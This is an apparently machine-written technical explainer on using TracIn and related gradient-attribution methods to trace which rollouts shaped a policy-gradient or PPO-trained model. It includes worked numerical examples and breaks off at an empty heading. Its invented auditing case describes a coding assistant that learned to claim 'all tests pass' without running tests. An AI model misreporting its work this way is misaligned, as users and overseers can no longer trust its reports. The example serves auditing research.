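# TracIn and Related Gradient-Tracing Methods Applied to Policy-Gradient Training

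## Background: policy-gradient training and gradient tracing

TracIn estimates how much a single training example changed a machine-learning model's behavior. It adds up how far each training update that used the example moved that behavior. TracIn was designed for supervised learning, where a model trains on a fixed set of labelled data. Policy-gradient training is a branch of reinforcement learning that includes the algorithms that popularized reinforcement learning for language models. Its training examples are the model's own outputs, so it is less obvious what a TracIn score measures.

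### How a policy-gradient run proceeds

The model being trained is called the *policy*. In any situation, it assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy or, in a game or robot simulation, one episode.

Training alternates between sampling and updating. In each *training round*, the policy produces a batch of rollouts, and a scoring procedure (such as a second model that imitates human preferences or a program that checks answers) gives each rollout a reward. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's parameters, and the next round begins with fresh rollouts from the adjusted policy. A policy-gradient run uses its rollouts while they are recent and then discards them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning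 from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this with deep Q-networks, an older method that stores past samples and trains on them again.

For a single rollout, the basic update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\eta$ for the learning rate (the step size), $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the response fastest. $A$ is the *advantage*, a number for how much better the rollout did than some baseline. With a batch, the optimizer averages this expression over the rollouts.

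The sign of the advantage determines whether an update makes a response more or less likely. If $g$ is the gradient of the response's log-probability, a small step of $\eta A g$ changes that log-probability by about $\eta A \lVert g \rVert^2$, and $\lVert g \rVert^2$ cannot be negative. For example, if a one-parameter policy gives a response probability 0.2 and the gradient of its log-probability is 0.8, one update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the probability to about 0.213 when the advantage is +1 and lowers it to about 0.188 when the advantage is −1.

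The policy-gradient rule comes from differentiating the expected reward. The derivative equals the average, over rollouts drawn from the current policy, of reward times the gradient of the log-probability, so it can be estimated from a batch of samples without differentiating the reward function. Each round needs new rollouts because the policy has changed since the last one. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the average direction unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy, which is why practitioners work with advantages rather than raw rewards. Rewards in a training log therefore have to be read relative to the baseline. A response with reward 0.7, in a batch where 0.9 was typical, has a negative advantage, so the update made it less likely.

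### PPO, GRPO and KL penalties

Clipping is one of three common additions to the basic update. It is used in proximal policy optimization (PPO), which permits several updates on the same batch of rollouts. Once the probability of a token or action has moved a set amount in the rewarded direction, clipping stops further updates from that token or action. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested repeated updates with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 at its best setting, while updates with no limit averaged −0.39. The negative average was due to one task, a running "half cheetah".

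PPO normally needs a second network, the critic, to estimate the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead samples several answers to the same prompt from the policy and computes the baseline from their rewards. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the critic is typically as large as the policy. Removing it therefore saves a lot of memory.

A KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a *reference policy*, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) says the penalty is meant to keep the model close to natural language and to what it learned in pretraining. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens the penalty to PPO's limit on movement, but PPO measures movement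 from the *sampling policy*, the version that generated the current round's rollouts, while the reference policy stays fixed for the whole run. Many developers of reasoning models now train without the penalty.

### TracIn and its checkpoint version

Training-data attribution means trying to trace a model's output back to the training examples that most influenced it. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) defines an attribution method as a function that scores every training example's contribution to a chosen output. The direct way to get an example's score is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results, but scoring hundreds of thousands of examples this way would take as many training runs.

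TracIn avoids the retraining. It originates with Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, a Google paper that later work usually cites as "Pruthi et al." The idea is close to bookkeeping. Suppose each update uses one training example. Every update changes the loss on a test example by some amount (loss is a measure of error, so lower is better), and one can enter that change in the account of whichever training example the update used. For a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$, the ideal score is

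$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[\, \ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z') \,\big]$$

where $w_t$ stands for the parameters before update $t$ and the sum covers every update that used $z$. The accounts balance: over all training examples, the scores add up to exactly the fall in test loss between the start of training and the end.

Two things stand in the way of using this definition as it is. One would have to know the test example while training was still going on. Real updates also average over many examples at once, and there is no obvious way to divide a change in loss among them. A first-order approximation deals with the shared updates. When the step is small, the change in test loss is roughly the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients,

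$$\eta_t \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

and because the gradient of a batch is the mean of its members' gradients, each member's share follows at once. A positive product means that a step taken to reduce the loss on $z$ also reduces the loss on $z'$. Garima and colleagues reserve the plain name TracIn for the sum of these products over all the updates that used $z$. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits they compared the approximation with the actual change in loss at each step, for 100 test images, and found a correlation of 0.978.

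The derivation still works if the test loss is replaced by any other differentiable scalar function of the parameters. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the score for a general *target function* of this kind. For a policy, a natural choice is the log-probability of a given action or response. A rollout's *gradient alignment* is the dot product of its log-probability gradient with the gradient of the target function. The score for policy-gradient training is the gradient alignment multiplied by the advantage and the learning rate.

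Computing the full sum requires the parameters at every update, which in effect means replaying the run. The practical version, TracInCP, makes do with *checkpoints*, copies of the parameters saved along the way:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{c} \eta_c \, \nabla \ell(w_c, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_c, z)$$

Here the sum runs over the checkpoints, $w_c$ is the parameters saved at checkpoint $c$, and $\eta_c$ is the learning rate in the training leading up to it. The formula assumes that training visits each example exactly once between checkpoints. It ignores the order of those visits, which Garima and colleagues consider an improvement because another run would shuffle the data differently. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the formula loses some accuracy because it uses gradients from only a few points in training. In the original experiments, the researchers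 mislabelled 10% of the images in a training set and ranked all the images by their TracInCP influence on their own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, against less than half for two rival methods. This is good evidence that the score finds outliers, but weaker evidence that it can identify which examples taught a particular behavior, because the test measured only each image's influence on itself.

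Reinforcement learning violates TracInCP's assumption that training visits each example once between checkpoints. A rollout from round 12 is used only in that round's updates, so evaluating its gradient at the round 40 checkpoint as well would credit it with an update that never happened. Garima and colleagues do allow a reading of TracInCP under which this makes sense, as an estimate of what an example would have done had training visited it at each checkpoint. But tracing the history of an actual run requires evaluating each rollout only in its own round, which restores the information about training order that TracInCP discards.

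### The contrast with influence functions

The best-known alternative to TracIn, described in Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), instead estimates how a test loss would change if a training example were given slightly more weight and the model were fitted again. Like TracIn, the formula, $-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$, combines two gradients, but it places between them the inverse of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, to account for how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move in each direction. On a simple digit classifier, the predictions closely matched real retraining. The derivation assumes a fixed list of training points and parameters that minimize the loss over that list. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) states the requirement as a single stable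 minimum with an invertible Hessian, and Li and colleagues observe that large generative models rarely meet such conditions. A policy partway through reinforcement learning has no fixed list of training points, since every round replaces the data. TracIn needs neither the minimum nor the inverse. When a dataset holds two copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing, so a deletion-based measure gives both copies a score near zero, whereas TracIn credits each for the updates it took part in. This difference matters in policy-gradient training because a policy that has settled into a habit produces hundreds of near-copies.

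### An auditor's question

An invented example shows what such a score should do. A company trains a coding assistant with reinforcement learning for 300 rounds of 1,000 rollouts each. After release, users notice that it often writes "all tests pass" when it has run no tests. An auditor wants to know which of the 300,000 rollouts led to this unintended behavior. The auditor has a log of the rollouts with their advantages, and a checkpoint from every round.

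An auditor who wants to know which rollouts taught a model to claim falsely that "all tests pass" can start by searching the log for that phrase, but the search is not enough. In some rollouts that contain it, the model ran the tests and reported the result truthfully. Others had negative advantages, so training on them discouraged the habit. Rollouts without the phrase may also have strengthened the habit, because all responses share the same parameters. The auditor therefore picks a target function, such as the log-probability of "all tests pass" at the end of a transcript in which no test ran, and ranks the rollouts by their TracIn scores. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, asks which rollouts taught a language model a behavior, and how an auditor can tell whether the ones a method names really were responsible.

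TracIn may understate the influence of early rollouts in policy-gradient training, because each update affects which rollouts are sampled later. Suppose that one of the 1,000 rollouts in round 5 contained a false claim and happened to get a large advantage. The update made the claim a little more likely. Ten rollouts contained it in round 20 and a hundred in round 60, and most of them scored well. TracIn may assign nearly all the credit to the hundreds of later rollouts and credit the one from round 5 only for its own small update, even though the later ones might never have existed without it. Supervised learning doesn't have this problem, because removing one image from a dataset leaves the other images unchanged.

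Hu and colleagues describe a circular dependency between data and model, and warn that scores that ignore it can contain errors that may compound exponentially over rounds. Differentiating more carefully through the recorded data does not remove this dependency. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes unrolled differentiation, which follows one example's effect through every later update, but the batches in its formula are fixed in advance. In a policy-gradient run the policy samples them at random, and Hu and colleagues point out that this sampling is not differentiable. They therefore confine attribution to a single round, within which the rollouts are fixed. The auditor's question, however, covers all 300 rounds, and every logged rollout after the first round came from a policy that earlier rollouts had changed.

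## Scoring rollouts in a plain policy-gradient run

The simplest run to score has no clipping or KL penalty and makes one update per training round on that round's rollouts. Only these updates change the parameters, so any change in the policy's behavior between the first and last rounds comes from them.

### From one update to a score

Let $f(\theta)$ be the target function, for example the log-probability of one particular response. When an update moves the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the approximate change in the target:

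$$f(\theta_{t+1}) - f(\theta_t) \approx \nabla f(\theta_t) \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)$$

The error is roughly proportional to the square of the step's length. In a plain run with $B$ rollouts in the batch, the step is

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \frac{\eta_t}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} A_i \, \nabla \log \pi_{\theta_t}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Putting this step into the expansion turns the change in the target into a sum with one term for each rollout:

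$$\frac{\eta_t}{B} \, A_i \, \big[ \nabla \log \pi_{\theta_t}(y_i \mid x_i) \cdot \nabla f(\theta_t) \big]$$

The expression in brackets is the gradient alignment. A rollout's TracIn score is the sum of these terms over every update that used it, and a plain run uses each rollout in only one update. The factor $1/B$ is the same for the whole batch, so we can fold it into the learning rate. The formula assumes plain gradient steps. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the step, so they need a different formula.

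For a language model, the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) therefore write the policy-gradient loss as a sum over tokens, each with its own advantage. A rollout's score is likewise a sum of token contributions.

Sign conventions vary between papers. Garima and colleagues count a fall in test loss as positive influence. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts a minus sign in front of the dot product because it uses the gradient of a loss that training minimizes. With the formula above, a positive score means the rollout's share of the update raised the target.

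An argument from game theory supports splitting a shared step into one term per rollout. The Shapley value divides a joint payoff by giving each participant the amount it adds on joining a group, averaged over all the groups it could join. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to the examples in a training batch. Under the first-order approximation, an example adds the same amount whichever others are present, so its Shapley value is the learning rate times the gradient dot product.

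When Wang and colleagues trained GPT2, a small language model, the first-order estimate of a step's effect was generally within 10% of the actual change. A second-order estimate, which includes a term for the interaction between examples, came within 4%. This term reduces the value of an example when the batch contains many similar ones. The plain score lacks it, which may matter more in policy-gradient training, where near-copies are common, than in pretraining.

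### The four sign combinations

The learning rate is always positive, so the signs of the advantage and the alignment determine whether a rollout raised or lowered the target.

| | Positive alignment | Negative alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive advantage** | Target rises: training rewarded a response that moves with the target | Target falls: training rewarded a competitor |
| **Negative advantage** | Target falls: training punished a response that moves with the target | Target rises: training punished a competitor |

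A keyword search of the training log will usually miss the rollouts in the bottom right cell because they don't contain the behavior. Training discouraged these rollouts, yet they made the behavior more likely. This is possible because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1, so when one response becomes less likely, others must become more likely.

The redistribution is easiest to follow in a policy that stores one adjustable number, a *logit*, for each response. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For such a policy, the gradient of $\log \pi(a)$ has the entry $1 - p_a$ for response $a$ and $-p_v$ for every other response $v$, where $p$ is the current probability. An update with a negative advantage reverses these signs, so $a$'s logit goes down and every other logit goes up in proportion to that response's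 probability. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) analyzes this update for the tokens of a language model and proves that the punished token always becomes less likely. If the remaining tokens were equally likely beforehand, their relative shares stay the same. Otherwise, the update can only concentrate those shares further on the tokens that were already more likely.

Hu and colleagues found both target-raising combinations in a simulated driving task. Their target was the log-probability of choosing "slower" when the car is close behind another vehicle. Early in training, the highest-scoring records paired "slower" with a positive advantage or another action with a negative one, and the traffic situation hardly mattered. Later, the top records came mostly from situations like the target's, which suggests that the policy had learned to tell situations apart. Near the end of training,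 most scores were close to zero and the ranking was mostly noise.

### A two-step run

This example run is small enough to check by hand. It has one prompt and three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which start with equal logits, so each has an initial probability of 1/3. The learning rate is 0.1, each update uses one rollout, and the target function is $\log \pi(b)$.

In step 1 the policy samples $a$, which gets an advantage of −1. With the logits in the order $a$, $b$, $c$, the gradient of $\log \pi(a)$ is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and the gradient of the target is (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). Their dot product is −1/3, so the score is

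$$0.1 \times (-1) \times (-\tfrac{1}{3}) = +0.033$$

The update changes the logits to (−0.067, 0.033, 0.033) and the probabilities to about (0.311, 0.344, 0.344). The target's actual rise is 0.032. Training did not sample $b$ in this step, but $b$ and $c$ each gained half of the probability that $a$ lost.

In step 2 the policy samples $b$, with an advantage of +1. The rollout's gradient and the target's gradient now both equal (−0.311, 0.656, −0.344), and their dot product is 0.646, so the score is +0.065. The actual change is +0.063. The scores for the two steps add up to 0.098, while the target rose by 0.096 over the run.

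Both scores are slightly too high, and for this kind of policy the error is always in that direction. The log-probability of a response is a concave function of the logits, so the tangent line at the current point lies above the true curve. The actual change in log-probability is therefore a smaller rise or a larger fall than its score. This may not hold for a neural network, because its logits depend nonlinearly on its parameters. In both cases, the error depends on the step size. With a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.1, step 1 would score +0.333, but the actual rise would be only 0.237.

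### When punishment lowers the alternatives too

It would be a mistake to conclude that punishing $a$ always helps $b$. In the same kind of policy, the alignment between two different responses is

$$-p_a - p_b + \sum_v p_v^2$$

which is negative when the probabilities are equal but can turn positive when a third response dominates. Suppose $a$ and $b$ have probability 0.05 each and $c$ has 0.90. The alignment of $a$ with $b$ is then +0.715, so a rollout of $a$ with advantage −1 scores −0.072 for $\log \pi(b)$. The update lowers $b$ from 0.050 to 0.047 along with $a$, and $c$ climbs from 0.900 to 0.911. *SPS* (2026), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning for language models, calls this the squeezing effect: punishing an unlikely token can lower nearly all the others and raise only the dominant one. Whether two responses compete therefore depends on the policy's current probabilities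 as well as on the responses.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) suggests that punishment alone can substantially improve a model at a realistic scale. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, was trained on 7,500 problems and updated only on its wrong answers, each with a reward of −1. Its single-attempt accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2% to 75.7%. Training only on correct answers reached 74.1%, and full GRPO, which uses both, reached 76.3%. All of the improvement in the wrong-answers-only run came from punished rollouts, so an auditor who looked only at rewarded rollouts would have found nothing to examine.

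The result probably depends on what the model could already do. *ExPO* (2025) argues that negative updates alone are ineffective unless the model already gives correct outputs a high probability. This model solved most of the problems before training. Zhu and colleagues likewise describe the method as refining existing knowledge, since the probability taken from a wrong answer goes to outputs that were already likely.

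### What the scores add up to

In the two-step run, the scores of all the rollouts added up to nearly the whole change in the target. The same holds for a plain run of any length if the steps are small and the target function stays the same. The scores break down the actual change update by update, in the order the updates happened.

This total is a net figure, because advantages in a batch usually have both signs and often some rollouts raise the target while others lower it. If one rollout scores +0.40 and another −0.38, the target rises by 0.02, and it makes little sense to attribute 2,000% of the rise to the first rollout. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they computed the percentage of a total that came from each source of text, and they left out the sources whose totals were negative. Comparing the scores themselves is safer than comparing percentages.

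A rollout's leave-one-out effect is the difference its removal would have made to the final policy. This can differ greatly from the rollout's score, even when all later rollouts stay fixed. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses, one of which is $b$, and its only parameter is the logit of $b$. The probability of $b$ starts at 0.5, and every update uses a rollout of $b$ with advantage +1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each rollout's score is $0.1 \times (1 - p_b)^2$, so the first one scores 0.025. After about 100 updates, the probability of $b$ has reached 0.9, and the latest rollout scores 0.001. The scores sum to about 0.59, which matches the rise in $\log \pi(b)$.

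If we delete the first rollout and replay the rest, the run is one step shorter, since all the updates follow the same rule, and it ends with $\log \pi(b)$ lower by 0.001. Deleting any other rollout has the same effect. The deletion effects add up to about 0.1, a small part of the actual rise. The first rollout did move the target by 0.025 when training used it, but without it, later updates would have made up almost all of the difference. The scores are therefore needed to explain how the habit formed, but a high TracIn score doesn't guarantee that filtering out a rollout and training again will work. That decision requires the deletion effect. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their TracIn scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation.

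### One use, one checkpoint

A policy may write the same ten-word answer in round 3 and again in round 90, but the two rollouts have different gradients because the parameters have changed, and their advantages may even have opposite signs. Treating them as the same example is therefore less natural than it is for repeated passes over a fixed dataset. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that when later data depend on the current policy, attribution should attach to a particular occurrence of a sample rather than to every occurrence of the same content. Liu and colleagues use an even smaller unit, one appearance of a sample in one minibatch, because PPO can use the same sample several times within a round.

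In the two-step run, the scores are wrong if a rollout counts outside its own round. TracInCP would score both rollouts at both checkpoints, giving $a$ a total of 0.066 and $b$ a total of 0.131. The sum is 0.197, about twice the actual change. With 300 checkpoints, the overcount could reach a factor in the hundreds.

Dividing by the number of checkpoints would fix the scale, but the ranking could still be wrong. Alignments can change sign during training. For example, punishing $a$ raises the probability of $b$ while the three responses are equally likely, but lowers it once $c$ has reached 90%. The advantage is also specific to its round, because the baseline usually rises as the policy improves. Multiplying the old advantage by a new gradient therefore gives an update that training would not have made in either round.

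Under the hypothetical reading that Garima and colleagues allow, the all-checkpoint sum also applies to examples that were never in the training data. An auditor could use it to check whether a suspicious transcript from another model would have pushed this one toward the same habit at any stage of training. For a policy-gradient run, the auditor would first have to decide what advantage to assign the transcript at each checkpoint.

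Summing scores over many checkpoints makes sense for a whole class of rollouts, because the class has members in many rounds even though each rollout counts only in its own. In the invented case of the coding assistant, the auditor could add up, round by round, the scores of every rollout that contained a false claim about tests. The resulting curve would show when these rollouts reinforced the habit. Summing also avoids part of the problem with early rollouts, since any credit misplaced between the false claim in round 5 and its successors cancels in the total. However, the total does not show which rollout started the habit.

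Wang and colleagues made a similar breakdown of how GPT2's pretraining data, which came from 16 kinds of source, affected the model's loss on a mathematical text. Over the first 10,000 updates, papers from a scientific archive contributed far more than their share of the data would suggest. The contribution of general web pages was helpful in the first few updates, then harmful, and finally settled near zero. A single score for web pages over all of training would have hidden these changes.

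### Choosing the target function

The score answers a question about the target function and nothing else, so the choice of target can change the ranking completely. The two-step run shows this for three different targets:

| Target function | Step 1: $a$, advantage −1 | Step 2: $b$, advantage +1 | Actual total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log \pi(b)$ | +0.033 | +0.065 | +0.096 |
| $\log \pi(b) - \log \pi(c)$ | 0 | +0.100 | +0.100 |
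| Probability of $b$ or $c$ | +0.022 | +0.010 | +0.032 |

**One response's log-probability** is the simplest choice and takes little compute, since it needs only one gradient at each checkpoint. It makes sense when the auditor has a specific output to explain. For a long response, it also measures the exact wording, much of which has nothing to do with the behavior. Because of the logarithm, a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. This helps in finding the rollouts that first made a behavior possible, but it may also draw attention to changes that no user would notice.

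**An average over probe responses** depends less on the wording of any one response. Shu and colleagues used the average log-probability of a validation set of human-preferred solutions, each with its reasoning, and scored every new episode against it. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each checkpoint needs only one gradient vector for all the probes. However, opposing effects cancel, so a rollout that strongly raises the log-probability of half the probes and lowers that of the other half gets a score near zero.

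**A contrast between two responses** subtracts the log-probability of one from that of the other. In the two-step run, step 1 scores zero for the contrast between $b$ and $c$ because it raised both equally, and all the credit goes to the rollout that favored $b$. The softmax normalizer cancels in the subtraction, so for this simple policy the contrast is linear in the logits and the score is exact. Nautiyal built a contrast for a language model that had learned to answer one nonsense word, "frobnitz", with another, "QZXBT". He used two written sentences that were identical except that one contained the trained word and the other a neutral word. Changes that only make the model more fluent should affect both sentences equally and cancel. The choice of neutral word matters because if that word becomes more or less likely for unrelated reasons, the score will reflect that too.

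**Expected return**, the average reward that the policy earns, is the natural target for someone who wants to know which rollouts helped training and which got in its way. It is awkward to use directly. Hu and colleagues give two reasons: the situations that matter depend on the policy itself, so there is no fixed test set, and raw returns vary so much that the scores become noisy. Their substitute fixes a policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to supply the samples and weights each log-probability by an advantage estimate. For whole responses it takes the form

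$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \big[ \hat{A}_{\text{ref}}(x, y) \, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ only supplies the test samples and is unrelated to any KL penalty. The gradient of this function equals the gradient of the expected return when $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that supplied the samples and the advantages are accurate, although the function's value is not the expected return. Hu and colleagues therefore draw new samples from the current policy in every round. This changes the target each time, but with one update per round the scores should still add up to roughly the change in expected return. Liu and colleagues instead sample from the final policy, which keeps the target fixed and ties it to the trained model.

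A return target can reveal bad training signals because the score uses the same advantage the optimizer used, even if it was wrong. In FrozenLake, a small grid-navigation game, Hu and colleagues examined the records with the most negative scores and compared their advantages with more careful estimates from many extra rollouts. A large share had the wrong sign, so training had pushed the policy toward poor moves and away from good ones.

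**The rate of a sampled behavior** needs more work. Users notice how often a model does something, in whatever words, and the usual way to measure this is to sample responses and count. Nautiyal, for instance, measured his planted behavior as the fraction of 20 test prompts whose sampled response contained the trained word. A count has no gradient, for the same reason that a program that checks answers has none. The solution is the one that policy-gradient training itself uses. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if a response shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, and let $r$ be the behavior's rate on a given prompt. Then

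$$\nabla r = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \big[ h(y) \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big] = r(1 - r) \, (\bar{g}_1 - \bar{g}_0)$$

where $\bar{g}_1$ is the average log-probability gradient of responses that show the behavior and $\bar{g}_0$ is the average for those that don't. In effect, the detector of the behavior plays the part of a reward. Mahrooghi and colleagues derive an expression of the same form for correct and incorrect answers, with $\sqrt{r(1-r)}$ in front because GRPO divides advantages by their standard deviation.

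Using the behavior's rate as the target instead of a log-probability can reverse the ranking of steps. In the two-step run, step 1 scores more than twice as much as step 2 when the target is the rate of "anything except $a$", but about half as much when it is $\log \pi(b)$. However, estimating the rate's gradient takes fresh samples from every checkpoint, and the estimate is poor when the behavior is rare. If one response in 1,000 shows the behavior, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one instance, and $\bar{g}_1$ will depend on that single response. Behaviors that training creates are usually rare in the early rounds, which are the rounds an auditor most wants to understand. For those rounds, the average log-probability of a fixed set of known instances is the more practical target, although it traces only the wordings in the set.

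## Scoring a PPO run with clipping

PPO trains on each batch several times, so a rollout's TracIn score is a sum over several updates. The policy changes between those updates, and PPO reweights every token or action according to how much its probability has changed. Two rollouts with the same advantage and gradient alignment at the start of a round can therefore end it with quite different scores.

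### The clipped objective and its gradient

Repeating the plain update on the same rollouts would save sampling, but Schulman and colleagues report that it often changes the policy destructively. PPO's objective uses a *probability ratio* in place of the log-probability:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{sampling}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $s_t$ is the situation in which the policy took it, $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{sampling}}$ is the sampling policy. A ratio of 1.09 means that the action has become 9% more likely since the policy sampled it. For each action, PPO maximizes

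$$L_t(\theta) = \min\big( r_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t \big)$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit. A common choice is $\epsilon = 0.2$, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

The minimum determines when clipping takes effect. If the ratio has risen to 1.27 and the advantage is +1, the two candidates are 1.27 and 1.2, so the objective is 1.2, a constant with no gradient. If the advantage is −1, the candidates are −1.27 and −1.2, and the smaller one, −1.27, still changes with the ratio. If the ratio has instead fallen to 0.7, an advantage of +1 keeps its gradient, while an advantage of −1 gives the constant −0.8.

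The derivative of the ratio equals the ratio times the derivative of the log-probability. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, write out the gradient case by case, which comes to

$$\nabla L_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_t > 0 \text{ and } r_t > 1+\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } A_t < 0 \text{ and } r_t < 1-\epsilon \\ r_t \, A_t \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

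The clipping rule is deliberately one-sided. If updates on other rollouts have made a rewarded action less likely, it keeps its gradient so that training can restore it. A punished action that has become more likely also keeps its gradient, with more weight than at the start of the round because its probability ratio has risen.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the same rule as a mask $M_t$, which is 1 if $A_t(r_t - 1) \le 0$ or $|r_t - 1| \le \epsilon$, and 0 otherwise. With this mask, a rollout's TracIn score in a PPO run is

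$$\sum_{u} \eta_u \sum_{t} M_{t,u} \, r_{t,u} \, A_t \, \big[ \nabla \log \pi_{\theta_u}(a_t \mid s_t) \cdot \nabla f(\theta_u) \big]$$

where $u$ runs over the updates that used the rollout and $t$ over its actions. The mask and the ratio are the only new factors, and both can change at every update.

The ratio can leave the range even with clipping. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the objective's incentive and not the ratio itself, and Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratios reached 40. After an action loses its gradient, its ratio still changes when updates on other actions change the shared parameters. The ratio may move further out, or it may return to the range, in which case the action regains its gradient on a later pass. An auditor therefore has to evaluate the mask at every update to get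 the score right.

Clipping also widens the gap between a rollout's score and its leave-one-out effect. Suppose a batch contains ten near-copies of a rewarded response. Together they push the response's ratio past 1.2 on the third pass, and then all ten gradients become zero. Without one copy, the ratio would have risen more slowly, and the other nine gradients would have stayed nonzero for longer. The round might have ended with almost the same policy. Each copy still has a clearly positive score because it contributed to the updates that happened.

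### What the start-of-round checkpoint leaves out

At the start of a round, the current policy is the sampling policy, so every ratio is exactly 1 and no action is outside the clipping range. Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order there. A score that uses only this checkpoint is therefore the plain policy-gradient score, even if the code differentiates the full clipped objective, and it reflects none of the clipping later in the round.

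An example with a single action shows the size of the error. The action has advantage +1 and a constant gradient alignment of 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.2, and training passes over the action four times as its ratio rises. The table omits the learning rate because it is the same throughout.

| Pass | Ratio | Actual weight | Weight implied by the first checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
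| 2 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 3.27 | 4 |

Scoring with the start-of-round checkpoint overstates this action's contribution by 22%. The score leaves out the growing weight on passes 2 and 3 but includes a fourth update that contributed nothing, and these two errors partly offset each other.

When a punished action's ratio falls, both errors make the first checkpoint's estimate too large in magnitude. With an advantage of −1 and ratios of 1.00, 0.91, 0.82 and 0.73, the actual weights sum to −2.73, but the first checkpoint implies −4, which is 47% too large. If updates on other rollouts instead raise the ratio through 1.00, 1.09, 1.18 and 1.27, clipping never applies and the weights sum to −4.54, so the estimate of −4 is too small in magnitude.

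This error changes the ranking because it affects some rollouts more than others. Suppose training makes ten passes, and the action in the table stays above 1.2 from the fourth pass onward, so its total remains 3.27. A second action has an alignment of only 0.5, but its ratio barely moves, so it contributes about 5 over the ten passes. Scoring both actions from the first checkpoint gives 10 and 5, which reverses their order.

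In most of their control experiments, Hu and colleagues collected 2,048 records per round and trained on them for ten passes in minibatches of 64, with $\epsilon = 0.2$. That makes 320 updates per round, and only the first starts from the sampling policy's parameters. Their full formula sums over every update that used a record, but their filtering method uses only the first checkpoint, which saves an extra pass through training. There is little alternative when filtering, because the records to drop must be chosen before the updates take place.

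The rollouts are fixed within a round, so an auditor who has the order of the minibatches and the optimizer's state can replay the updates after the run and compute each term with its actual ratio and mask. If replaying the round would take too much compute, the auditor can use the next round's checkpoint instead. Dividing each token's probability under that checkpoint by its probability under the sampling policy gives its ratio at the end of the round. Tokens whose ratios finished far outside the clipping range in the rewarded direction probably lost some of their updates, so their scores are less reliable. Tokens whose ratios finished near 1 probably lost few, although a ratio can leave the range and come back.

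In large language-model runs, the ratios may not be exactly 1 even at the start. Developers often sample with one program and train with another, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an extreme case in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many subnetworks. A small numerical difference can change the route and produce a ratio of around 900. If the token's advantage is negative, the one-sided rule doesn't clip the ratio, so the token distorts the update with around 900 times its normal weight. A score that assumes a ratio of 1 would miss this token's huge influence, which a score that uses the actual ratio would correctly flag.

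### Clipping inside a rollout

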